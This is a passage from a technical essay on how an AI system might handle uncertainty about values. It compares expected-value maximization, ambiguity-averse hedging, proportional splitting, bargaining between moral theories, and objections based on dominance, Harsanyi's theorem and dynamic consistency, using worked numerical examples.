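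Equal weights also depend on how someone counts the options. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, notes that people whose pension provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar people offered four stock funds and one bond fund put four-fifths into stocks. An AI that gave each value hypothesis an equal share would make the same mistake whenever its designers listed four versions of one moral theory as separate hypotheses.

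### When ambiguity concentrates a portfolio

In 2012, Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal gave a theoretical defence of equal weights. Their investor has a best estimate of how returns behave but prepares for the worst behaviour within some distance of it. As that distance grows, the best portfolio approaches equal weights, because the worst case does most damage to a concentrated portfolio. On one way of measuring distance, the worst case costs the investor an amount proportional to √(x₁² + x₂² + …), where the x's are the shares of the money in each asset. For two assets, the square root is 1 if all the money is in one and 0.71 if it is split evenly. When the distance is large enough, this cost outweighs everything the investor believes about the assets.

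The result depends on the investor being equally unsure about every asset. Raman Uppal and Tan Wang showed in 2003 that if an investor trusts the estimates for some assets more than others, aversion to ambiguity can make the portfolio less diversified than Markowitz's. Phelim Boyle and co-authors similarly concluded in 2012 that investors who know some assets well will hold only those assets if the others are ambiguous enough.

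For example, suppose two uncorrelated assets have the same variance and the same estimated return of 8 percent above the safe rate. A maxmin investor subtracts a margin of error from each estimate before applying Markowitz's formula. If both margins are 1 point, the investor puts equal amounts in each asset. If the second asset's margin is 5 points, its lowest plausible return is 3 percent, compared with 7 percent for the first, and the investor splits the money 70 to 30 in favor of the first. If the second asset's margin is 8 points or more, the investor holds none of it.

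Value hypotheses probably differ in ambiguity in most cases. Designers may have a fairly good idea of how to score people's health and almost none of how to score friendship or beauty. A rule that penalizes options for relying on poorly understood scores would then take resources away from the values its designers understand least, although protecting such values is one of the main reasons for hedging. Whether aversion to ambiguity favours diversification therefore depends on which values are ambiguous.

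### Moral value and the long run

Diminishing utility may not carry over from money to moral value. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao describes a game-show contestant who has won $50,000 for charity. The contestant can stop or answer another question, with a 10 percent chance of ending with $1 million and a 90 percent chance of losing everything. Each $5 buys a mosquito net, and every net does as much good as the one before. Diminishing utility could explain stopping if the contestant were playing for personal gain. For the charity, though, the gamble does twice as much good on average as stopping, because its expected winnings are $100,000 and the nets have no diminishing returns.

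Many people would stop anyway, and Zhao doesn't think this is obviously wrong. In another of the paper's cases, 1,000 people have a deadly disease. Response A has an even chance of saving all of them or none, while response B is certain to save 400. A saves 500 on average, but many people would choose B. Zhao argues that even these people should usually maximize expected value, because each decision they make is one of a long series.

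Suppose 100 cities face the same choice and their results are independent. If all of them choose A, together they save 50,000 people on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. If all choose B, they save 40,000. The chance that A saves no more people than B is only 2.8 percent. As the number of decisions n increases, the expected total advantage of the riskier options grows in proportion to n, but the spread of results grows only in proportion to √n. If a series of independent choices is long enough and no single choice outweighs all the others, anyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse will prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the higher expected value, even if the choices differ. Someone risk-averse enough to be an exception might pay $5 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10.

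This shows only that the policy is better as a whole, so Zhao adds that a person should choose the best plan for the whole series of decisions and then follow it in each one, even when a safer option looks better in isolation. The same reasoning applies to choosing a rule for everyone to follow. Zhao concedes that the argument about a person's own plan fails for someone who has only a few decisions left, or who faces one decision whose stakes are far larger than the rest.

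The argument also fails for most uncertainty about values, because it depends on the risks being independent. Suppose an AI faces the 100-unit decision 100 times and gives everything to project A each time. If the correct hypothesis were drawn anew for each decision, with a 0.6 chance of hypothesis 1, the total score would average 6,000 with a standard deviation of about 490. It would have about a 2 percent chance of falling below the 5,000 points that even splits guarantee. But hypothesis 1 is either right in all 100 decisions or wrong in all of them, so the total is either 10,000 or 0. The chance of doing worse than even splits is 40 percent, the same as in a single decision.

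Zhao sets moral uncertainty aside and says in a footnote that, for this reason, the argument can't extend to it. A limited version might still apply if an agent's decisions depend on many unrelated questions of value with similar stakes, because its mistakes about them will partly cancel out. But some questions, such as whether anything matters besides well-being, affect nearly every decision. The version about a rule for everyone is also less reassuring for AI systems than for people. Because people disagree about values, a society of expected value maximizers still spreads its resources over many hypotheses. Thousands of copies of one AI system, however, would share the same credences and back the same hypothesis.

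The correlation removes an argument for maximizing expected value, but it isn't an argument for hedging. An agent that only adds up points has no reason to prefer a safer option over a gamble between 10,000 points and nothing if the expected total is the same. Its designers would need another reason to care about the spread of outcomes, and some philosophers find one in how people give to charity.

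### One charity or several

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with a case they call Torn Up, in which Jane intends to give away her fortune. One moral theory implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and another that she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credences in the two theories. They point out that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, seems to divide its budget between "worldviews" on a similar principle.

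Expected value maximization would put all the money in one charity, as in the 100-unit example. Suppose Jane has credence 0.6 in the theory that favours deworming, and each theory assigns 5 points to a dollar given to the charity it favours and 1 point to a dollar given to the other. Giving $100 entirely to deworming has an expected value of 340 points, and the 60/40 split has an expected value of 308.

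The case for choosing a single charity is strongest for small donors, because a gift that is tiny relative to a charity's budget will hardly change how much good the next dollar does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a donor torn between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. They accept that expected value can justify a split if returns diminish, but think returns may be linear in some cases where people still want to split.

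Even a donor who wants to hedge may have reason to give to only one cause. Suppose the donor thinks total spending on two causes should be split 60 to 40, and other people already give $50 million to each. A donor with $1,000 brings the total closest to that ratio by giving everything to the first cause. A donor with $50 million would give $40 million to the first and $10 million to the second. Splitting a small gift makes sense only if the donor wants to hedge that gift rather than total spending. An AI system that controls a large share of the world's resources would be more like the large donor.

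The case for proportional splitting therefore rests mostly on intuition, which may be unreliable. Lloyd reports that in some experiments people also divide their resources in proportion to probabilities when they are unsure about facts, which looks like a mistake. Lloyd replies that the intuition about moral theories holds up much better on reflection, but this is one philosopher's judgment, and other people may find that their intuition fades.

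### Where literal splitting fails

Proportional splitting doesn't apply to choices that don't involve dividing anything, such as whether to push someone in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. Even when there is something to divide, it can lead to terrible results. In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Mining Safari, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in Shaft A and 20 canaries in Shaft B. Blocking one shaft with bricks saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Dividing the bricks between the shafts, as proportional splitting would require, washes debris into both and kills every animal.

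The person deciding has equal credence in two views. On Peter Singer's, a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's. On Shelly Kagan's, it counts for a quarter as much. Kaczmarek and colleagues give these scores:

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If the bricks are the resource, splitting them proportionally means partly blocking both shafts, which is the worst option on both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues recommend blocking neither. An error in the table affects whether that option maximizes expected value. With the table's scores, blocking Shaft B has the higher expected value, 12.5 to 12. But 6 giraffes and 12 canaries should score 18 and 9, which puts blocking neither ahead, 13.5 to 12.5.

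In their Procreation case, the projects cancel each other out. Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or mosquito nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the two theories score the result as follows:

- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
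- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

An even split between fertility and contraception scores zero on both theories, the same as wasting the money, while giving everything to mosquito nets scores 3 on both. But if a utilitarian and an anti-natalist each controlled half the money and chose independently, neither would buy nets. Whatever the other did, the utilitarian would gain 5 points by funding fertility and only 1.5 by buying nets, and the anti-natalist would have the same incentive to fund contraception. Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, because each person does what is best by their own standard, but together they do worse by both standards than they could have.

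### Bargaining between hypotheses

Two people in that situation could make a deal, and several philosophers have proposed that an agent should act as if its moral theories could too. In 2009 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates. The forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes the idea as under-specified and tries to formalize it. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the proposal, weighting the delegates by the agent's confidence in each theory. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) instead imagines that each theory has a representative, who receives a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's confidence in that theory and bargains with the others over how to use them.

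Kaczmarek and colleagues turn this second idea into a definite rule. Each representative can spend its share alone, so the proportional split is what happens if there is no deal. If another option would be better by both theories, the representatives agree to the one that maximizes the product of their gains:

(score under hypothesis 1 − d₁) × (score under hypothesis 2 − d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two sides' scores if they fail to agree, which economists call the disagreement point. John Nash proposed this solution in 1950 and proved that only it satisfies four conditions: rescaling either side's scores doesn't change the choice, no available option is better for one side and at least as good for the other than the chosen one, sides in identical positions get identical results, and removing an option they wouldn't have chosen changes nothing. For a given total gain, the product is larger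 when the gains are more even, so gains of 4 and 4 give 16 while gains of 2 and 6 give 12.

In Torn Up, any change to the proportional split is worse according to one of the theories, so no deal is possible and Jane keeps that split. In Procreation, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the representatives agree to spend everything on nets. Expected value also favours nets there, but the two methods give different results when the credences are unequal. If Jane has credence 0.7 in total utilitarianism, maximizing expected value gives everything to fertility. Bargaining gives about 34 percent to fertility and the rest to nets, which is better according to both theories than a 70/30 split between fertility and contraception.

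When the options can't be divided, bargaining needs a different starting point. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each representative's chance of making the decision equals the agent's credence in its theory. In Mining Safari, this lottery is a coin toss, with an expected score of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither scores 16 and 8, so both representatives accept it.

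Sometimes no bargain is possible. If the agent has credence 0.1 in a theory that requires pushing the man in front of the trolley and 0.9 in one that forbids it, the agent would push him one time in ten under the lottery. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to take whichever option is most likely to win the lottery. But in such conflicts that means choosing the option most likely to be right. MacAskill and Ord showed that this rule can lead an agent through a series of swaps to an option that is worse on every theory.

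### What the bargain depends on

Bargaining gives the same result when a theory's scores are rescaled, so it doesn't need a common unit, and no theory can dominate just because its values are enormous. Like the logarithmic rule, it also ignores real differences in stakes. Instead of an exchange rate, the agent needs a disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no fact that could settle what it should be, since the theories aren't really negotiating. They consider three candidates: doing nothing, giving each theory its worst available score, and picking a theory at random, weighted by credence, and following only that theory.

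They use a version of Nash's solution that maximizes the product of the theories' gains, each raised to the power of the credence in that theory. This is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. The disagreement point can greatly affect the result. In the variant of the 100-unit example where a unit spent on B is also worth half a point under hypothesis 1, A gets 20 units if disagreement means doing nothing, which scores zero under both hypotheses. The logarithmic rule gives the same result. If disagreement means the worst available scores, which are 50 and 0, A gets 60 units. The random choice also gives A 60 units, as does the market rule of Kaczmarek and colleagues.

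Some disagreement points even reintroduce fanaticism. Suppose an agent has credence 0.99 in hypothesis 1, which scores option P at 1 and option Q at 0, and credence 0.01 in hypothesis 2, which reverses those scores. If failing to agree would score −200 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, the bargain selects Q, the option favoured by the hypothesis with only 1 percent credence. This happens because almost any deal is much better than disagreement under hypothesis 1.

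The result also depends on how the agent groups its decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed budget to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Each theory cares much more about one choice than the other:

| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
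|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over both choices together, she lets the two die and funds extinction work, which scores 9 on each theory. If she bargains over them one at a time, the theories conflict directly on each choice and have nothing to trade, so she flips a fair coin for each. Her expected score is then zero on both theories.

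Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that an agent should bargain over the largest plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should. People can't decide on a complete plan for the rest of their lives, which keeps the problem manageable. An odd consequence for AI systems is that two systems with the same credences could reach different verdicts on the same choice if one could plan further ahead.

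Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that bargaining, like the ex-ante version of the smooth rule, rates a weighted coin toss for the whole budget as highly as a split when returns are linear. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss the coin. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a version of expected value that first normalizes the theories. In the 2024 journal version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they softened this to saying that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor "clearly inferior".

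### Property rights and trades over time

Lloyd also objects that Nash bargaining can give a theory less money because it is risk-averse. Lloyd sees no reason why risk aversion should reduce a theory's share. Suppose an investment banker has credence 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. The second theory is risk-neutral, but the first is risk-averse and scores h percent of the budget as √(h/100). With the random-choice disagreement point, global health gets about 50 percent of the money instead of 60. With the worst available scores as the disagreement point, it gets about 43 percent.

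Lloyd's own proposal treats the theories as property owners in a market. As in the later paper with Kaczmarek and Plant, each theory receives a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it, and theories trade only when both gain. Lloyd replaces Nash's product with a rule called Position Maximin. Each theory ranks the acceptable deals, and the rule selects the deal whose lowest position across the rankings is highest. Because the rule needs only rankings, it can include theories that don't treat risk in the standard way. But a deal's position depends on which other deals are on the list, so adding a deal that isn't selected can change the result.

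In Lloyd's theory, the owners can also trade influence over one decision for influence over another. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories. It has 100 units to spend now on D or E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E or F. Each unit spent on D is worth 10 points on the first theory and 1 on the second, the values for F are reversed, and E is worth 2 on both. If each theory spends its own half both times, the agent spends 50 units on D, 100 on E and 50 on F, which scores 750 on each theory. If the second theory gives up its half now in return for the first theory's half later, the agent spends 100 units on D and 100 on F, which scores 1,100 on each.

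An agent that hedges each decision separately will miss trades like this. To make them well, it must foresee which decisions it will face, and Lloyd accepts that this makes the theory complicated to apply. The agent's credences may also change before the second half of a trade is carried out. Lloyd would then recalculate the whole series of trades with the new credences, so a theory whose share was given up early may get little in return if the agent has since lost confidence in it.

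## Dominance objections: hedges that every hypothesis ranks lower

A hedge gives up expected value, normally in return for a higher score under at least one value hypothesis. Some hedges offer no such gain because another option dominates them, meaning it is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one.

The extreme version of maxmin, which admits every credence, ranks an option that scores (1, 10) equal to one that scores (1, 2), because the lowest score is 1 in both cases. The rule therefore allows either choice, although the first option is 8 points better under hypothesis 2. Maxmin never ranks the dominated option strictly higher, because raising a score can't lower the minimum. The tie disappears if every admissible credence gives each hypothesis some weight. For example, if credences in hypothesis 1 range from 0.45 to 0.75, the lowest expected value is 3.25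 for the first option and 1.25 for the second.

The usual repair for the extreme version is a lexical rule, under which the agent breaks ties in the lowest score by comparing the next-lowest scores. Here the agent takes the first option, because 10 is higher than 2. But any increase in the second option's lowest score, such as a change from (1, 2) to (1.001, 2), would make the agent switch to it. This violates continuity, one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

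The repair also makes the choice depend on how finely the agent divides up its hypotheses. Between (1, 10) and (3, 1), the lexical rule picks the first option, because the lowest scores tie and 10 beats 3. If the agent splits hypothesis 1 into two versions that each give the options the same scores as before, the scores become (1, 1, 10) and (3, 3, 1). The next-lowest scores are now 1 and 3, so the rule picks the second option. Breaking ties by expected value avoids this problem, but a slight change in the lowest score can still reverse the choice.

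### Two hedges that lose to two gambles

A more serious problem arises when an agent makes several choices. Suppose an AI has equal credence in two hypotheses and faces two decisions whose scores add up:

- Decision 1 is between a gamble that scores (10, 0) and a hedge that scores (4, 4).
- Decision 2 is between a gamble that scores (0, 10) and a hedge that scores (4, 4).

If the AI considers each decision separately, maxmin takes the hedge both times, because the hedge's worst case is 4 and the gamble's is 0. The smooth rule with a square-root φ also takes both hedges, since it scores each hedge at 2 and each gamble at about 1.58. The two hedges total (8, 8), but the two gambles would total (10, 10), which is better under both hypotheses. An expected value maximizer takes both gambles, since each is worth 5 and each hedge is worth 4.

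Neither hedge looks like a mistake by itself, because each beats the gamble it replaces under one of the hypotheses. Making φ less concave doesn't remove the problem, because an agent with any strictly concave φ will accept some sure score slightly below 5 in place of either gamble. If it accepts that score in both decisions, its total is less than 10 under each hypothesis.

People make the same mistake with money. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which participants see two decisions together. They choose between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25 percent chance of gaining £10, and between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75 percent chance of losing £10. With real money at stake, 28 percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss. The risky gain and the sure loss together offer the same odds, with both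 possible totals 10 pence higher.

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that someone who makes each decision separately can lose in this way even when the gambles are unrelated, unless the person has constant absolute risk aversion, which corresponds to an exponential φ. That exception doesn't cover gambles on value hypotheses, which are correlated because the same hypothesis is right in every decision. Rabin and Weizsäcker also restate Bruno de Finetti's theorem that, when gambles are correlated, anyone who decides separately and isn't risk-neutral can end up with a dominated combination. An agent with an exponential φ and α = 0.1 still takes both hedges in the example above.

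The losses can add up when an AI system makes many decisions or runs as many copies that can't see one another's choices. Suppose 500 copies face one of the two decisions and 500 face the other. The total under each hypothesis is 4,000 if they all hedge and 5,000 if they all gamble.

Defenders of hedging can reply that an agent should apply its caution to whole policies. If the AI compares combinations of choices, both maxmin and the square-root rule select (10, 10). Seeing the combinations also helps people. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's survey of the US population, 66 percent of participants facing large hypothetical stakes chose the dominated pair when they saw the decisions separately, but only 6 percent did when they chose among the four combinations.

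A whole policy can still hedge if the gambles don't balance. Suppose 700 copies face Decision 1 and 300 face Decision 2. If all of them gamble, the total is 7,000 under the first hypothesis and 3,000 under the second. Under maxmin, applied to the total, 300 copies gamble in each decision and the other 400 hedge, which gives 4,600 under each hypothesis. The copies can come close to this without communicating if everyone facing Decision 2 gambles and each copy facing Decision 1 gambles with probability 3/7. But their designers have to know roughly how often each decision will arise.

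Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that even a slight tendency to judge decisions in isolation can produce dominated choices. In the two-decision example, an agent still takes both hedges if it gives a weight of 0.7 to the square-root value of its total and 0.3 to the square-root values of the separate results.

### Harsanyi's theorem for value hypotheses

Even an agent that considers its whole policy at once has to give up a plausible principle in order to hedge. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining the preferences of the members of a society. With value hypotheses in place of people, it has three premises:

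- Each hypothesis ranks options, including lotteries, as expected utility theory requires. Its ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies independence.
- The agent's overall ranking meets the same conditions.
- The overall ranking respects Pareto across hypotheses. If every hypothesis ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the agent, and if at least one of them ranks it strictly higher, the agent does too.

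It follows that the agent ranks options by a weighted sum of their expected scores, with a positive weight for each hypothesis. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof about people that needs little mathematics, and it adapts easily to values. Let W(x, y) be the value the agent places on an outcome that scores x under hypothesis 1 and y under hypothesis 2, and set W(0, 0) at zero. Now compare two lotteries:

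- an even chance of (x, y) or (0, 0)
- an even chance of (x, 0) or (0, y)

Under hypothesis 1, both lotteries offer an even chance of x or 0. Under hypothesis 2, both offer an even chance of y or 0. Neither hypothesis favours either lottery, so by Pareto the agent must be indifferent too. Since the agent's own ranking follows expected utility theory, it values each lottery at the average value of its outcomes. That gives

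W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y)

When all the outcomes score zero under hypothesis 2, the agent must rank them as hypothesis 1 does. A sure 5 under hypothesis 1 is as good as an even chance of 10 or 0, so W(5, 0) is half of W(10, 0). In general, W(x, 0) is proportional to x, and W(0, y) is proportional to y. Therefore

W(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y

This sketch assumes that outcomes such as (x, 0) and (0, y) exist. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, outline a proof that works without that assumption. They also note that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which prompted various later proofs.

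The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A weight of 0.6 could reflect a credence of 0.6 in a hypothesis, or a credence of 0.3 in a hypothesis whose points count double. One way to bring in the credences is to extend the overall ranking to prospects that differ in how probable each hypothesis is. If this wider ranking still satisfies the axioms and Pareto, each weight equals the credence multiplied by a fixed exchange rate. The exchange rates can then be defined as whatever the agent's ranking implies. This doesn't make the argument for expected value circular, because the definition settles only the rates, and the axioms and Pareto stop the weights from changing with the scores.

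That restriction rules out hedging, because a concave φ in effect gives a hypothesis more weight when its score is low. For an AI that acts over many steps, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that the same weights must apply in every state and under every policy.

A comment on the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* shows how an AI that varies people's weights between options can choose one that everyone ranks lower. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both prefer the breast cancer cure. Suppose the AI counts Alice's score twice for breast cancer, which mostly affects women, and Bob's twice for prostate cancer. The prostate cancer cure then wins, 210 to 180. Szabo and Modgil prove a similar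 result for moral uncertainty. If the context can change the credences freely enough, a broad class of rules will sometimes choose an action that every moral theory ranks lower than an alternative.

Harsanyi's theorem also requires all the rankings to use the same probabilities for facts. An AI can meet this requirement by applying its own forecasts to every value hypothesis, but the requirement fails if each hypothesis is part of a worldview with its own factual beliefs. Two worldviews might then support the same plan for incompatible reasons, one because it includes a forecast of rain and the other because it includes a forecast of snow, so their agreement would be weak evidence for the plan.

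### What each kind of caution gives up

A rule that hedges must violate at least one of the premises. The smooth rule violates Pareto across hypotheses if it applies φ to final scores, and independence if it applies φ to expected scores. For example, if φ is the square root, an agent that applies it to final scores prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0, even if every hypothesis gives these same scores and so ranks the gamble higher, at an expected 5.

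A designer might add an exception that makes the agent follow the hypotheses whenever they all agree. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* says this exception is hard to argue against, but that an agent with it would no longer satisfy the expected utility axioms. Its preferences can even form a cycle. For example, suppose a third option scores (1, 6) for certain, which the square-root rule values at 1.72 at equal credence. The agent prefers the sure 4, valued at 2, to the third option, and the third option to the gamble, valued at 1.58. But the exception makes it prefer the gamble to the sure 4.

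A coin toss between two options can dominate a hedge that neither option dominates. If the only alternatives to (4, 4) are (10, 0) and (0, 10), neither dominates it, but a fair coin toss between them does, because its expected score is 5 under both hypotheses. An agent that applies the square root to expected scores takes the toss, although it ranks (4, 4) above each option the coin could select. If it instead applies the square root to final scores, it takes the hedge even though the toss dominates it.

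### Undominated choices and the weights behind them

Some hedges remain undominated even when coin tosses are available. A defender of expected value can describe these hedges as expected value maximization by using the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald published in 1947. Each option can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected scores. If the set of available points is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, then every undominated option maximizes a weighted sum of the scores for some set of weights. This is because a straight line can touch the set at that option without crossing into it. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that even someone who follows Wald's minmax rule always chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility.

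The convexity condition matters. None of the options (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45) dominates another, but no weights make the compromise, (45, 45), best, because it is always worth 45 and one of the extremes is always worth at least 50. Allowing lotteries makes the set convex, and a fair coin toss between the extremes, with expected scores of (50, 50), then dominates the compromise.

A choice can maximize a weighted sum of the hypotheses' values even if the weights differ from the agent's credences. In the 100-unit example, the square-root rule gives project A about 69 units at a credence of 0.6. Because the frontier is a straight line, this split maximizes the weighted sum only at equal weights, where every split is worth 50. To describe the agent as an expected value maximizer, we would have to say that its credence is 0.5 and that it picked 69/31 arbitrarily from equally good splits.

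The same weights also don't fit all of the agent's choices. Suppose each unit spent on B becomes worth 2 points under hypothesis 2 instead of 1. The square-root rule then gives A about 53 units, and the only weights that make this split optimal are 2/3 for hypothesis 1 and 1/3 for hypothesis 2. The agent would appear to have become more confident in hypothesis 1 because spending on B became more effective. The complete class theorem guarantees only that some weights fit each undominated choice, which is compatible with hedging, so it offers little support for acting on one's actual credences.

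The theorem also allows weights of zero, which can lead to dominated choices. An agent that gives hypothesis 2 no weight is indifferent between (1, 10) and (1, 2), as extreme maxmin is. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that an option in a closed convex set is undominated if and only if it survives a series of rounds. The first round keeps the options with the highest weighted sum, and each later round uses new weights to choose among those that remain. Some weights may be zero in earlier rounds, but all must be positive in the last. So expected value maximization can need a lexical tie-breaker too.

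Commenters on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discuss whether an AI that maximizes a weighted sum could still carry out a fair compromise. In their example, one agent wants nearly the whole universe turned into paperclips and another wants staples. Each would have a 30 percent chance of winning a fight, so both would gain from an even lottery. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum has no reason to prefer the lottery to the better of the two outcomes. One commenter suggests tossing a coin before building the AI and letting the result determine which weighted sum it maximizes. Another objects that the agents would then have to find a fair deal entirely by themselves, and the AI would not share their preference for it.

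### Which premise to reject

Some moral theories don't fit the first premise. For example, they may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or give one value absolute priority over another. This limits the scope of Harsanyi's theorem, but designers have already accepted the premise if they have written each hypothesis as a scoring function and use it to calculate expected scores.

A defender of hedging could instead drop the requirement that the agent's overall ranking be complete. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon show in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that a set of weighted sums then replaces the single one. As with Bewley's rule, the agent may then hedge in the 100-unit example, but it has no more reason to split evenly than to give everything to A. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the Pareto condition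 still requires utilities to be combined as a weighted sum for a broad class of incomplete rankings that are sensitive to ambiguity.

Rejecting Pareto has more support in debates about people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention several philosophers, including Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who accept the principle for outcomes that are certain but not for risky prospects. Suppose two people can either have 20 units of well-being each or take a coin toss that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. Each expects 20.5 from the toss, but the result is certain to be unequal, so an egalitarian may reject the toss.

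This argument is much weaker for value hypotheses, because they aren't people who can be worse off than one another. The agent cares how well things go under the hypothesis that is right. Suppose it must choose between (4, 4) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The toss gives an even chance of 10 or 0 under the right hypothesis, whichever that is, and by that hypothesis's standard this is better than a sure 4. Refusing the toss therefore protects against a factual risk that is worth taking by the same standard. A designer who still finds the chance of a zero unacceptable should ask whether the hypotheses themselves are too tolerant of risk.

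Giving up only a little of Pareto wouldn't let an agent depart far from weighted sums either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that violates the principle only slightly is close to a weighted sum.

A defender of hedging can best reject the independence premise. Gilboa and Schmeidler's reason for weakening it applies here too, since mixing a bet on one hypothesis with a bet on the other protects against being wrong about values. If an agent applies a strictly increasing φ to expected scores, gives every hypothesis some credence and evaluates whole policies, it can hedge without ever choosing a dominated policy. But it then has to treat a coin toss as real protection. In the last example, the agent prefers the toss to (4, 4), but if the toss selects (10, 0), it would rather switch to (4, 4).

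## Consistency objections: changed plans and refused information

An agent that tosses a coin to hedge between value hypotheses will want to toss again once the coin lands. Suppose it has equal credence in two hypotheses and values an option by taking the square root of its expected score under each, then averaging. It values (10, 0), which scores 10 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, at 1.58, and it values (0, 10) the same. It values a fair coin toss between them at 2.24, because the toss has an expected score of 5 under both hypotheses, so it tosses the coin. If the toss yields (10, 0), the agent has an option worth 1.58 and again prefers a toss worth 2.24. If it always acts on its current preferences, it will never stop tossing.

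This can lead to large losses. A maxmin agent that admits every credence would give up 1 point for each toss, since a toss raises its lowest expected score by 5. If it starts with (10, 0), then after ten tosses it has either (0, −10) or (−10, 0), and the option it started with dominates both.

The preference for tossing violates independence. The toss is an equal mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 10), while mixing (0, 10) with itself gives (0, 10). Because the agent is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), independence requires it to be indifferent between the toss and (0, 10), but it prefers the toss. Preferring to toss again after the first toss also violates dynamic consistency, because the plan the agent judged best at the start was to toss once and accept the result.

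### Is a coin toss a real hedge?

The argument for calling the coin toss a hedge is that, before the coin lands, the expected score is 5 under each hypothesis. The argument against is that the agent still ends up with (10, 0) or (0, 10), exactly as if it had picked one directly.

An agent that applies the square root to final scores instead of expected scores gains nothing from the toss, so it has no reason to keep tossing. But this version of the rule violates Pareto across hypotheses.

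*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) uses randomizing to test a choice. A man called Blaise must choose between a secular life and one of many faiths, each with a jealous god. If one of the gods exists, the right faith scores 9, a wrong one −11 and a secular life −10. If none exists, any faith scores −1 and a secular life 0. Blaise finds every faith attractive and has no reason to favour one, so he considers picking at random. With 25 faiths, a random pick has an expected score of −10.2 whichever god exists. A secular life is therefore better than a random pick whether or not one of the gods exists.

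Blaise first blames the randomizing. Then he realizes that picking one faith outright would be just as arbitrary, and would make sense only if he gave its god a probability of at least 5 percent. He can't give 5 percent to each of 25 gods, so he chooses the secular life. An AI with 25 equally plausible value hypotheses, each of which rewards only exclusive devotion, could reason the same way. Nehring accepts that this reasoning, like minimax regret, makes a choice depend on which other options are available.

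### A question the agent would rather not ask

A hedger can also change its plan when it learns something about values. Suppose an AI has credence 1/3 in hypothesis V1 and knows only that V2 and V3 share the other 2/3. This is Ellsberg's urn with hypotheses in place of colours. The AI must choose between project 1, which scores 10 points under V1 or V3, and project 2, which scores 10 points under V2 or V3.

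| Plan | V1 | V2 | V3 | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back project 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Back project 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Project 2 produces value under V2 and V3, whose combined credence is exactly 2/3, so its expected value is 6.67 however the two divide that credence. V3 might have no credence, in which case only V1 would contribute to project 1's expected value. A maxmin agent therefore plans to back project 2.

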